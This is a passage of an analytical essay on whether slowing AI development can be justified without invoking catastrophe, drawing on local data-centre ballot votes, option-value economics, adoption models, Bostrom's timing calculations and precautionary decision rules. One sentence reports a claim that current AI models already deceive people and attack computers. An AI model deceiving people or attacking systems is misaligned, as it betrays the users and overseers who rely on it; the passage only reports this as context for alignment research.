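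The statement doesn't define buy-in, which could mean a good result in an opinion poll, a vote in parliament, or a referendum in every country. These would give very different answers. Hardin cites a poll that the institute released with the statement, in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to include everyone outside the 5%, some of whom could want fairly light rules or have no opinion. The 64% were answering a question about safety, so the poll doesn't show whether they would refuse a superintelligence that was certified safe.

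### The data centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, US voters could refuse data centres through local ballot measures, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a count of 41 local measures to restrict data centres, in ten states, while Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) gives thirteen states. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that 77% of voters were against the data centres and that citizens, not officials, had started more than half of the measures.

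These actions had practical effects, and even a town of 60,000 people could turn away development that the market favoured. In June, Monterey Park in California had voted 86% to 14% for a data centre ban that stopped at least one nearly "shovel-ready" project, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). The ban is permanent, as Baustin's *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (2026) notes. According to Ruddock, groups allied with the AI industry spent millions on the November elections and achieved little. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause on building data centres.

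People mostly voted this way because of ordinary harms, especially electricity bills and pollution. A typical AI data centre uses as much power as 100,000 households. But some voters also wanted the decision to be theirs. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists local control among voters' concerns, and Mahoney connects the votes to a long-standing demand by Black environmental activists for a "meaningful say" in what gets built near them. The two motives are hard to separate, because people rarely demand a say over projects they expect to be harmless, such as a new library.

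The votes may not have slowed AI at all, since a company that can't build in one town can try the next. Although they are good evidence that people can refuse a building, they do little to show that people can refuse a technology. Sloan (2026) was already pessimistic about refusing a technology in September, when *Pacing consensus* described the international coordination of AI as airy and abstract, with no political appeal, and a job for "the technocrats".

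If officials and executives quietly arranged a slowdown, they would show that a few hundred powerful people can make a choice, not that the public is in charge. The same is true of a promise among the heads of the big AI labs, which is a problem for Sloan's own argument because Sloan marched for such a promise. It might well make everybody safer, but Sloan's argument requires a slowdown that comes from voters or from people who answer to them.

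### Choosing to go ahead

A society that thinks hard about a technology and decides to build it at full speed has also made a choice. In 1990, Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear power stations and, on the same day, rejected a proposal to give up nuclear power altogether. The moratorium ran out, and in 2003 they voted against bringing it back, governing themselves just as much as they had in 1990.

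Sloan could answer that going ahead is poor evidence of choice, because it looks the same as drift. If a country builds AI as fast as it can, an outsider can't tell whether anyone decided to. This seems right, but it applies only when nobody has held a real vote. The Swiss vote of 2003 was convincing because voters had shown in 1990 that they could say no. A binding decision that could go either way would therefore do what Sloan wants, even if the result was to carry on.

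### Having the power to refuse

People may not need to refuse anything to be free. In political philosophy, republican theories of liberty define freedom as not being at somebody else's mercy. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives the modern version. A slave with a kind master may never receive an unwelcome order, but is still unfree, because the master could give one at any time. On this view, free people need a secure power to stop others from interfering with them, whether or not they ever use it.

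Applied to technology, this strongly supports the first half of Sloan's argument. If AI companies can remake everyone's working life without asking, people are at their mercy, even if the companies are generous. But a power to refuse would fix this even if people never used it to slow anything down. One of the November measures, in Janesville, Wisconsin, proposed such a power. According to Ballotpedia, the city would need voters' approval before allowing any development costing more than $450 million on part of an old car-factory site, where a developer wanted to build an $8 billion data centre.

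The best reply is that a power can fade if nobody uses it. British monarchs can in theory refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708, and hardly anyone thinks a king could do it now. If the public never turns down a technology, companies may stop taking the possibility seriously. So the public probably needs to use this power sometimes, but it doesn't need to use it on harmless technologies, because plenty of proposals will deserve to be rejected.

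### Whether the market has already asked

Sloan's machine god consists of customers, most of whom use chatbots voluntarily. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices bring together knowledge that no central planner could collect. On this view, a government that halts a popular product in the name of collective choice overrides millions of individual decisions.

People can each want to use something and also wish it didn't exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) tested this with American college students. On average, students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if the others kept using it, but they would have paid about $28 to have everyone, themselves included, give it up. Someone who looked only at the market would see strong demand and miss that many users felt trapped.

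AI could be similar. An office worker may use it mainly because colleagues do, and a company may build it mainly because its rivals do. In such cases a collective decision can give people something that separate purchases can't. But this depends on each user making things worse for the others. If the technology is certified free of harms, including this one, then the people who buy it are getting what they want, and Hayek's side has much the stronger argument.

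### People who didn't agree

Even a very popular slowdown restrains the people who voted against it, who were nearly a quarter of voters in the November measures. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Under this principle, a majority may be justified in slowing a technology because it fears blackouts, but not in halting a harmless one to demonstrate its own power. People whose work or medicine was delayed for that purpose could reasonably object that the majority had exercised self-government at the expense of their freedom.

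Letting a technology go ahead also binds people who didn't agree to it. Somebody who would rather live in a world without AI can avoid using it, but can't avoid a job market that it has changed. Since both options impose on people who disagree, the existence of dissenters doesn't settle which is right. The number of people a decision covers still matters, because local votes let Harwood and its critics make different choices, and a national moratorium wouldn't.

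People in other countries have an even stronger objection. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without safeguards for safety, workers and the environment. This would help stop companies from moving abroad, but American lawmakers would then be deciding how fast Kenya or Brazil gets AI, and nobody there can vote them out. People in those countries can make the same objection to an American company that builds superintelligence without consulting them. If self-government is the reason for slowing down, a slowdown that one country imposes on the rest is hard to justify on those grounds. The other countries would need to agree to it, which makes it much harder to arrange.

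### Making a bad decision to prove a point

Someone who turns down a good job just to prove that they can does prove it, but ends up unemployed. Similarly, a country that delayed a harmless vaccine for a year to show its independence would be making a terrible decision. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. Even someone who finds this too strict would probably agree that the value of choosing for ourselves is small compared with many deaths.

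A society could also wait until it has some other good reason to slow a technology down, and get the proof without any further sacrifice. Sloan's case for pausing AI is like this, since he also thinks that nobody understands these systems or can plan around their effects. If he is right about that, the proof adds a little to *v*, the benefit in the earlier game-theory examples that each side gets only if both slow down. If he is wrong, the proof alone seems much too small a benefit to justify halting something as useful as AI.

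Waiting could mean making the first attempt in an emergency, but that is Grace's argument for practice, and it needs a later danger.

### Whether any of this is valuable in itself

Choosing a slowdown together may be good apart from its results. Imagine two countries where AI advances equally slowly and life is otherwise the same. In one, a chip shortage causes the slow pace. In the other, citizens debated a slowdown, voted for it, and kept to their decision. Many people would think the second country has something valuable that the first lacks, even if nobody is safer or richer for it. Philosophers who think democracy is valuable in itself usually say it treats people as equals by giving each a say over the rules they live under.

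The citizens of a third country might also have an equal say, argue about AI just as carefully, and vote to build it quickly. If the second country is better than the first because its people decided together, then the third is better than the first for the same reason. So the value comes from deciding together, and people can have all of it without slowing anything down. Sloan's argument therefore doesn't establish independence in the fourth sense, in which a slowdown is good even if nothing further comes of it.

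To conclude that a slowdown has value apart from the technology's risks, someone would have to value restraint itself. The Amish come closest. Their word *Gelassenheit* means something like yielding to God and to the community, and for them, going without a car is partly a way to live as they should. Someone who shares their faith has a reason to hold back from a technology, however risky or safe it is. But that reason applies to people who have chosen that life, and a law imposing such restraint on everyone else would be hard to justify.

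## What waiting buys and what it costs

One reason to slow a technology down is that people might learn something while they wait. This is a more common reason than valuing restraint for its own sake, which few people do. Economists have studied the value of waiting since the 1970s, at first to decide whether to develop wild land, and their reasoning doesn't depend on the risk of a catastrophe. But waiting also has drawbacks, and for AI they could be enormous.

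### The value of keeping a decision open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that can be developed now or later but can't be restored. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Both papers showed that a planner who only compares average costs and benefits will be too quick to develop the land if better information is coming. The planner overlooks what Arrow and Fisher called "quasi-option value", the gain from postponing an irreversible decision when information will arrive in the meantime.

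Suppose a society can adopt a technology but can't give it up afterwards. The technology has a 60% chance of turning out well, which would gain the society 10 units, and a 40% chance of turning out badly, which would lose it 10. Waiting a year loses 1 unit if the technology turns out well.

| Choice | If good (60%) | If bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 9 | 0 | 5.4 |
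| Wait, learn nothing, then adopt | 9 | −10 | 1.4 |

The quasi-option value is 4 units (5.4 minus 1.4), which is what the information is worth to someone who waits. Waiting for the information is worth 3.4 units more than adopting now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly to stop people from confusing these two figures. Quasi-option value can't be negative, because nobody has to act on information, but waiting can still be a mistake. If waiting a year lost 7 units instead of 1, it would be worth only 1.8, and the society should adopt the technology immediately.

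The worst outcome in this example is a loss as large as the possible gain, not a catastrophe, so the argument is independent of risk in the second sense. It also works with only rough probabilities. If waiting is sure to reveal whether the technology is good, it is the better choice unless the technology is more than about 91% likely to be good. At the original odds, a 15% chance of finding out is enough to justify waiting.

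The argument fails in the certified-safe case, though, because a technology that is sure to be good is worth 10 if adopted now and 9 if adopted next year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, notes that the option to postpone has value only because people learn by waiting. The argument also depends on adoption being hard to undo. If people could spot a bad technology and drop it after losing less than 1.5 units, adopting it now would be better than waiting, even if waiting brought perfect information.

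Very few studies have measured the size of quasi-option value in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests. Uncertainty justified more conservation there, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. The effect was much larger in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, where giving up the chance to learn for another year had a cost equal to more than 75% of what people would pay, on average, for the clean-up.

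Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate change, where postponing action avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Similarly, delaying a drug is irreversible for patients who die before they can take it. So slowing down may not keep the most options open.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

The example above also assumes that people learn the truth while nobody is using the technology. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without anyone cutting the forest down. But an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the California coast. When people can learn only by developing something, the possibility of learning is a reason to develop some of it.

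A small trial may be enough to learn whether a technology is good, just as a few exploratory wells can be enough to assess an oil field. Suppose a society tries the technology in the table on 5% of the population and learns within a year whether it is good or bad. If it is good, everyone else adopts it a year late. If it is bad, the society has lost only half a unit. The trial is worth about 5.2 units, nearly as much as learning the answer without a trial and far more than waiting without learning anything.

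The British technology scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could correct later, since he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. That means choosing technologies whose faults show up quickly and are easy to fix, and keeping alternatives available. An early moratorium doesn't achieve this by itself. It keeps the technology easy to change, but if the harms appear only in use, people will know little more at the end of it than at the beginning.

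For example, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that once language models are common in secondary education, it may be impossible to withdraw them even if they clearly harm learning. Collingridge's approach would be to let some schools use them while others keep their old methods, and compare the results. Schools would then come to depend on the technology more slowly, but no one would have to stop improving it.

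### Two models of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman also model mathematically how fast to adopt technologies like generative AI. The new technology makes every sector of the economy grow faster, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses. They call this a "disaster", a term that includes problems such as disinformation and mass unemployment. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't go back to the old technology. The longer people go without one, the more confident they become that none is coming. So the best policy is to adopt the technology first where it could do the least damage and let it spread as confidence grows.

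In their main example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to drop it, and the damage in each would be one to five times what the technology produces there. The chance that a disaster is still coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40 years. The best pace in this example reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

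The case for adopting a better technology more slowly depends on the assumption that its misuse becomes more damaging as it improves. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner, though gradual adoption is still best.

These figures don't justify a very long pause. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate even if nobody uses it, so people who wait get a better product. A moratorium on research would remove that benefit. In the model, people also learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that many misuses become apparent without widespread adoption, but they accept that early use might teach people more, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors. If there is no chance of a disaster, each sector should switch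 as soon as the new technology is better than the old one.

Gans (2024) studied the same question but assumed that regulators discover harms by watching people use AI, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Under that assumption, faster adoption usually reveals harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger if adoption can be reversed. Gans also warns that legal uncertainty can discourage useful work, citing a 35% fall in patents on medical implants when it seemed product liability might be extended.

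Which assumption is right probably depends on the harm. A trial with a few thousand patients can show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but not what happens to wages when nearly every employer uses AI, or to public debate when machines write most of what people read. The harms that appear only after almost everyone has adopted a technology are likely to be the hardest to reverse. People can learn little about them from a pause or a small trial, so the best they can do is adopt the technology slowly enough to notice trouble before everyone depends on it.

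### Slowing down for displaced workers

Going slowly can make sense even when nobody has anything left to learn. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, consider workers who lose their jobs to machines, take years to move into other occupations, and can't borrow enough to live on until their incomes recover. Firms don't take this hardship into account when they automate, so they automate too quickly.

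Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government should slow automation down even if it doesn't care about equality, because the hardship automation causes workers makes the economy less efficient. Under the best policy in their 2022 draft, automation takes 47 years to get halfway instead of about 20, and welfare rises by around 4%. The government would tax automation for roughly 40 years, until the affected workers had found new jobs or retired. Younger people can train for different work from the start, so the government has no reason to tax automation forever.

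The main assumption is that the government can't give or lend the workers enough money. If it could, they would be better off with fast automation and a cheque. Many governments are bad at this kind of compensation, so the assumption seems reasonable, but it means that some of the case for slowing down is a case for better unemployment insurance. If only one country taxes automation, it may also lose business to countries that don't, which is a reason for countries to act together.

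The workers in this model lose their jobs because the machines work well. That is still a harm, so this argument is also independent of risk only in the second sense.

### What the time is for

All of this depends on people using the extra time. Amodei argued in September 2026 that slowing AI down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception. He compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers now learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

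This is a strong argument against a pause in 2023 purely for alignment research, but a weaker one against a pause for other purposes. Legislators could have written laws, and teachers could have worked out what to do about homework. Engineers could have started work on verifying a pause, which doesn't require a model that schemes. Amodei adds that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", and that was also true in 2023.

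Another danger is that the argument never stops applying. In 2029 somebody could say that the models of 2026 were like bacteria, and that only the latest ones are worth studying. Amodei could answer that today's models already deceive people and attack computers, so researchers have real examples to work on. That seems right, and it suggests asking whether researchers have specific questions that they could answer with the models they have, but would not answer in time without a slowdown. This is a better test than whether future models will be more informative, because they always will be.

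The kind of slowdown also matters. If companies stop training new models but the old ones stay in use, people keep learning from them, and the models stay the same long enough to study properly. Sloan's complaint that language models change faster than anyone can make sense of them is a reason for this kind of pause. But people would learn little about any new abilities the next models will have.

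### Deaths during the delay

Delaying AI may do the most harm in medicine. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a delay of even a year would lead to a great many preventable deaths.

Barnett, who worried that a pause could become permanent, once estimated the effects of a ten-year pause in an online debate. He assumed that AI had a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that the pause would halve it. He also supposed that medical progress from AI could have saved the roughly 68 million people who would die each year during the pause. The pause would then lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of everyone alive, while lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That looks like a very bad trade to someone who cares only about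 people alive today.

On these assumptions, a pause is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points a year. Barnett's opponent in the debate agreed that, if future people counted for nothing, a pause that reduced the risk by less than about one point a year would be bad, but expected a notably larger reduction. The opponent was also in their mid-twenties and so had less to gain personally from faster medical progress. Barnett replied that an American man of 25 has about a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, and asked about older relatives.

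The weakest assumption is that AI would have prevented all of these deaths. If it prevented only a tenth of them, about 0.8% of the population would die because of the ten-year pause, slightly less than the one percentage point of risk the pause removed. A pause might also exempt specialised medical AI, in which case many cures wouldn't be delayed. But Barnett counted only deaths, and a pause would also leave people ill or poor for longer.

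But if AI were certified safe, nothing would offset the deaths caused by delaying it. Even if AI would prevent only 1% of deaths, more than 600,000 people would die because of a one-year delay.

### Bostrom's calculations

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes this comparison in much more detail and often favors hurrying. Bostrom likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

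He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it gives everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. If the only choice is between launching it immediately and never launching it, launching increases average life expectancy unless the chance of disaster is above 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

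People can also wait for safety research to reduce the danger. The table gives some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting the future.

| How much the risk falls each year | Starting risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1% of its level | None | None | None | None |
| By 10% | None | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| By 50% | None | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
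| By 90% | None | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A person with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of disaster by about 2.5 percentage points or more. When the starting risk is 1%, a full year's wait can't achieve this even if researchers remove the danger completely. The waits in the table are also short when safety research is very slow, because each year of waiting then reduces the risk very little.

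These waiting times assume that people know the risk. In another version of the model, people start out believing that seven levels of risk between 1% and 99% are equally likely, for an average of 50%, and they test the system as they improve it. If the true starting risk is 1%, the average wait ranges from zero to 1.6 years, depending on how quickly safety research progresses before and after the system is ready. People wait because they don't yet know that the system is fairly safe. This is another example of quasi-option value, but the result depends heavily on the prospect of catastrophe because people start with a very pessimistic estimate.

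Like supporters of a surgical pause, Bostrom thinks safety research goes faster with a more advanced system to study. So he typically advises getting a system ready quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. Amodei makes a similar assumption about when research is most productive, but thinks today's models are already close enough to learn from.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it counts only people alive today, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the enormous number who might live in the future. He also argues that most people would be appalled to be offered a very long life in exchange for a large chance that AI kills everybody. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

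Bostrom leaves out future generations and says a full answer would have to include them. Including them would probably justify much longer waits, but only if waiting makes extinction less likely, so it doesn't support a slowdown apart from that risk. The objection about people's preferences seems stronger. Bostrom's paper includes a version in which extra years matter less to people who already expect many. This makes the waits longer, but that version still counts only the length and quality of people's own lives. Many people also care whether their grandchildren grow up and whether humanity survives.

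Another reader pointed out that medicine might greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify longer waits, because people could live through them, but he doesn't estimate how likely such medical progress is.

The paper also helps identify who would be harmed by a delay. Old, sick and poor people have more reason to want superintelligence soon, even at higher risk. Unlike a healthy 20-year-old, many 85-year-olds can't wait ten years for a cure. A slowdown that gives society time to make sense of a technology mostly benefits people who will still be alive afterwards.

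### Rivals and other dangers

Anyone who slows down also risks losing ground to those who don't. A company may lose customers and staff, and a country may lose its lead in an industry or in weapons. Amodei wants pacing that keeps the United States' lead, which is one reason he takes verifying other countries' compliance seriously. Bostrom worries that research could move to less scrupulous developers, or that an exemption for national security could push it into the military.

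Competitive losses aren't the same as losses to the world. If an American company delays a harmless product and a Chinese company sells it first, American shareholders lose money and Chinese shareholders gain it, while customers still get the product. But if a medicine arrives a year late for everybody, people die and nobody else's gain offsets those deaths. So when a technology is certified safe, competition matters mainly because it makes the slowdown hard to maintain. Competition matters much more when being first brings military power or when the rival is more careless, but those are reasons to fear the technology.

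A delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that advanced AI could reduce most risks, including those from engineered organisms. Delay therefore tends to make humanity safer if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others, and less safe if it is small. If AI were known to be harmless, its ability to reduce other risks would be a strong argument for building it faster.

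### Progress that builds up during a pause

A pause may only postpone some changes, which then arrive all at once. Barnett worried that AI capabilities could jump at the end of a long pause because chips would have improved in the meantime. More efficient methods would build up too, and this stored progress is often called an overhang. At the rate Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, so a two-year pause would store up an eightfold gain in efficiency, not counting better chips.

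The real figure would probably be lower. Researchers who can't train large models have fewer chances to test their ideas, and investors have less reason to pay for chips that nobody is allowed to use fully. The participants could also agree to raise the limit on training gradually instead of removing it all at once. But then they would have to keep the agreement going after the pause, when everybody is impatient to start again.

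An overhang is bad even if the technology isn't dangerous. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, workers benefit when automation spreads slowly enough for them to find other jobs. If automation stops for two years and then two years' worth arrives in a month, workers may be worse off than if nobody had paused. Bostrom adds that people would miss the chance to get used to weaker systems first. For a society that wants time to adjust, a steady, slower pace is therefore better than a stop followed by a rush.

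### How long a slowdown could last without appealing to catastrophe

We can roughly estimate how much delay these ordinary benefits could justify. Suppose a technology provides 1 unit of benefit a year, so each year of waiting gives up 1 unit. Suppose also that its ordinary harms would cancel a quarter of that benefit for 20 years, until people learned to deal with them. Those harms would total 5 units. Another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lets people avoid more than 1 unit of harm.

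A generous guess is that people would learn enough in the first year of waiting to avoid half of the harm, enough in the second to avoid another quarter, enough in the third to avoid another eighth, and so on.

| Ordinary harm if nobody waits | H | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the benefits for 5 years | 1 | None |
| 30% of the benefits for 10 years | 3 | 1 year |
| A quarter of the benefits for 20 years | 5 | 2 years |
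| Half of the benefits for 20 years | 10 | 3 years |

The waits are short because people learn the easiest lessons first, while each extra year of waiting loses the same amount. Doubling the harm adds only about a year. If people learn more slowly, the wait can fall to zero. This happens even in the last row when the first year helps them avoid only a tenth of the harm, and later years less. The wait is also zero for a technology certified as safe, because H is zero.

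This calculation applies to a complete stop. Slower adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, can reasonably last much longer because people get many of the benefits in the meantime.

For AI as a whole, a pause of zero to about two years seems defensible on these grounds. The length depends mostly on how good people expect AI to be. Somebody who agrees with Amodei that it could soon cure most major diseases should think that H is tiny, since job losses and confusion would have to be as bad as millions of deaths a year to make a year's delay worthwhile. To justify a longer pause, that person needs to appeal to danger, as Amodei does. Somebody who expects AI to produce mostly office software and advertising can justify a longer pause without mentioning catastrophe, if they think its harms are large and long-lasting. The value of practicing for a later slowdown could justify a little more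 time, but that value depends on some later danger.

A slowdown that covered fewer uses could justifiably last longer. If exempting medical research and other valuable uses cut the losses from delay to a fifth, and people still avoided the same harms, the best wait in the first row would rise from nothing to two years. The case for waiting that doesn't rely on the risk of catastrophe is therefore strongest for particular uses that are hard to reverse and not urgently needed, such as putting chatbots in every classroom.

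## Precautionary rules that need no probability

Most of the calculations so far need at least a rough probability that the technology will turn out badly, but governments often restrict things without one. Many environmental treaties and food laws let officials act when a product could do serious harm, even if nobody can say how likely the harm is. Lawyers call this family of rules the precautionary principle.

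The precautionary principle supports independence in the first sense, since it lets people justify a slowdown without putting a probability on catastrophe. It does not support any stronger sense, because every version requires a possible harm as the reason for acting, whether a catastrophe or, in some versions, an ordinary harm. The principle would therefore give officials no reason to slow a technology that was certified safe.

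### The parts of the principle

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel treats every version of the principle as a combination of three parts: a harm condition (what damage people fear), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence has to be), and a remedy. Changing any part can produce a very different rule.

Four texts show the range of precautionary rules. The best known is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). About 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread statement in Wisconsin in 1998. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how EU officials should apply the principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes the strictest text, from a 1990s conference on Europe's seas, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*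 (2003).

| Text | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Anything short of full certainty | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any threat to health or the environment | Causes and effects not fully established | Take precautions, and make the activity's supporters bear the burden of proof |
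| European Commission | Danger to health or the environment beyond the level society has chosen to accept | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion |
| Seas conference | A serious enough worst case | A small doubt about safety | Stop the activity |

The Rio version is weak because it removes only one excuse for inaction. A government can still refuse to act on the grounds that the measures are too expensive. The Wingspread and seas versions are strong because they require action.

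Sunstein thinks the weak versions are truisms, because no sensible person demands complete proof before taking precautions. But he also cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step on global warming until "we are sure" that it is a problem. Steel gives the weak version a larger role. He interprets it as a rule about which decision procedures governments may use, and it excludes any that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. A government that follows it can't insist on a cost-benefit analysis that needs probabilities when none are available.

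The Commission's version is in between. Scientists first identify a possible harmful effect and evaluate the evidence as fully as they can. If the evidence can't settle how big the risk is, politicians decide whether it is acceptable. The Commission doesn't accept the lack of a "quantitative evaluation of the probability" as an excuse for inaction. Politicians should also listen to a minority of scientists, provided those scientists are credible. They may do nothing, fund research or warn the public. If they restrict something, they should weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and shouldn't aim for zero risk.

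Companies have to show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For most other products, consumers have to show that a product is dangerous, according to the official EUR-Lex summary *The precautionary principle*. Officials can shift that burden to the producer, but only case by case.

A precautionary restriction is provisional but has no fixed end date. The Commission wants it to last as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. A restriction could therefore continue indefinitely if nobody did the research, so the Commission also wants research to continue and officials to review the restriction regularly.

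World Trade Organization judges have also declined to require a numerical estimate of risk. In a dispute over growth hormones in beef, the appeal judges rejected the first panel's view that a risk assessment had to be quantitative and show some minimum degree of risk. The EU still lost the case in 1998, because its studies hadn't examined the specific danger from hormone residues in treated meat. Governments in such disputes therefore don't have to give a probability, but they do have to investigate the danger in question.

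### Jonas on bad forecasts

The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed an early rule of this kind in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, people should give the bad ones more weight. He argued that humanity can manage without a great improvement, but nobody has the right to gamble with its existence to get one.

John Harris and Søren Holm objected in 2002 that people who systematically discount one side of the evidence end up with distorted beliefs. This is a good objection to using Jonas's rule in research, but a weaker one to using it in government, where the aim is to avoid harm. Toxicologists already do something similar. They find a dose that seems safe for animals and usually divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. If rats tolerate 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the human limit is 0.1 milligrams per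 kilogram. Toxicologists can set this limit without believing that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats, or estimating the probability that they are.

Jonas also argued that it would be very unjust to mock alarmists when the disaster they predicted doesn't come, because "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). That is fair to people whose warnings worked, but it may be impossible to tell whether a warning worked, as with an uneventful pause. If no outcome can count against the pessimists, nobody can learn which of them to trust.

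### Gardiner and the best worst case

Decision theorists have a stricter rule for acting without probabilities, called maximin. You choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

Maximin is absurdly cautious when applied to every decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option is worth either 7 or 6 and the other either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is better, 6 rather than 5. If the better outcome were 99% likely for each option, the first would be worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.90.

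The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to special cases. Gardiner (2004) borrows three conditions from John Rawls:

- people have no probabilities, or good reason to doubt the ones they have;
- they care little about what they might gain by taking the risk;
- some of the outcomes they face are unacceptable.

In later work he added that the bad outcomes must be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that other writers set the same requirement under different names, including an "anti-paranoia requirement".

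Gardiner argued that climate change met the three conditions. Some outcomes would be catastrophic, nobody knew the chance of an abrupt change, and stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of the world's production. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked out that with a permanent 2% loss, Americans would double their incomes in 2062 instead of 2060.

The second condition is the hardest for most technologies to meet. A patient waiting for a cure, for example, cares a great deal about the possible gain. Technologies that would only make life slightly more convenient meet the condition more easily, and they are also the least harmful to delay.

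Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution requires almost no sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, nearly any sensible rule would justify it. Gardiner's rule is little help in the difficult cases, where the precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail.

Because these rules require outcomes to be realistic, they also depend on a rough judgement of likelihood, though not on a precise probability. Scientists can recognise a plausible mechanism without giving it a probability, but they would presumably stop calling the outcome realistic if they thought its chance was one in a trillion.

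### A lake on which two versions disagree

Minimax regret is an alternative to maximin. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option available in the same circumstances. You pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

In 1997, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson invented a case where the two rules conflict. A lake seems to be dying, and people can add iron acetate to it or do nothing. Some scientists think the iron will save the lake. Others think the lake will recover anyway, and a third group thinks it will die whatever anyone does. The iron would also harm animals that drink the water. Hansson counted the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

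| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin people should do nothing, since the worst outcome of doing nothing, −12, is better than the worst outcome of adding the iron, −17. Under minimax regret they should add the iron, since their greatest possible regret would be 5, less than if they did nothing. Hansson thought maximin gave the properly cautious answer. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to missed benefits.

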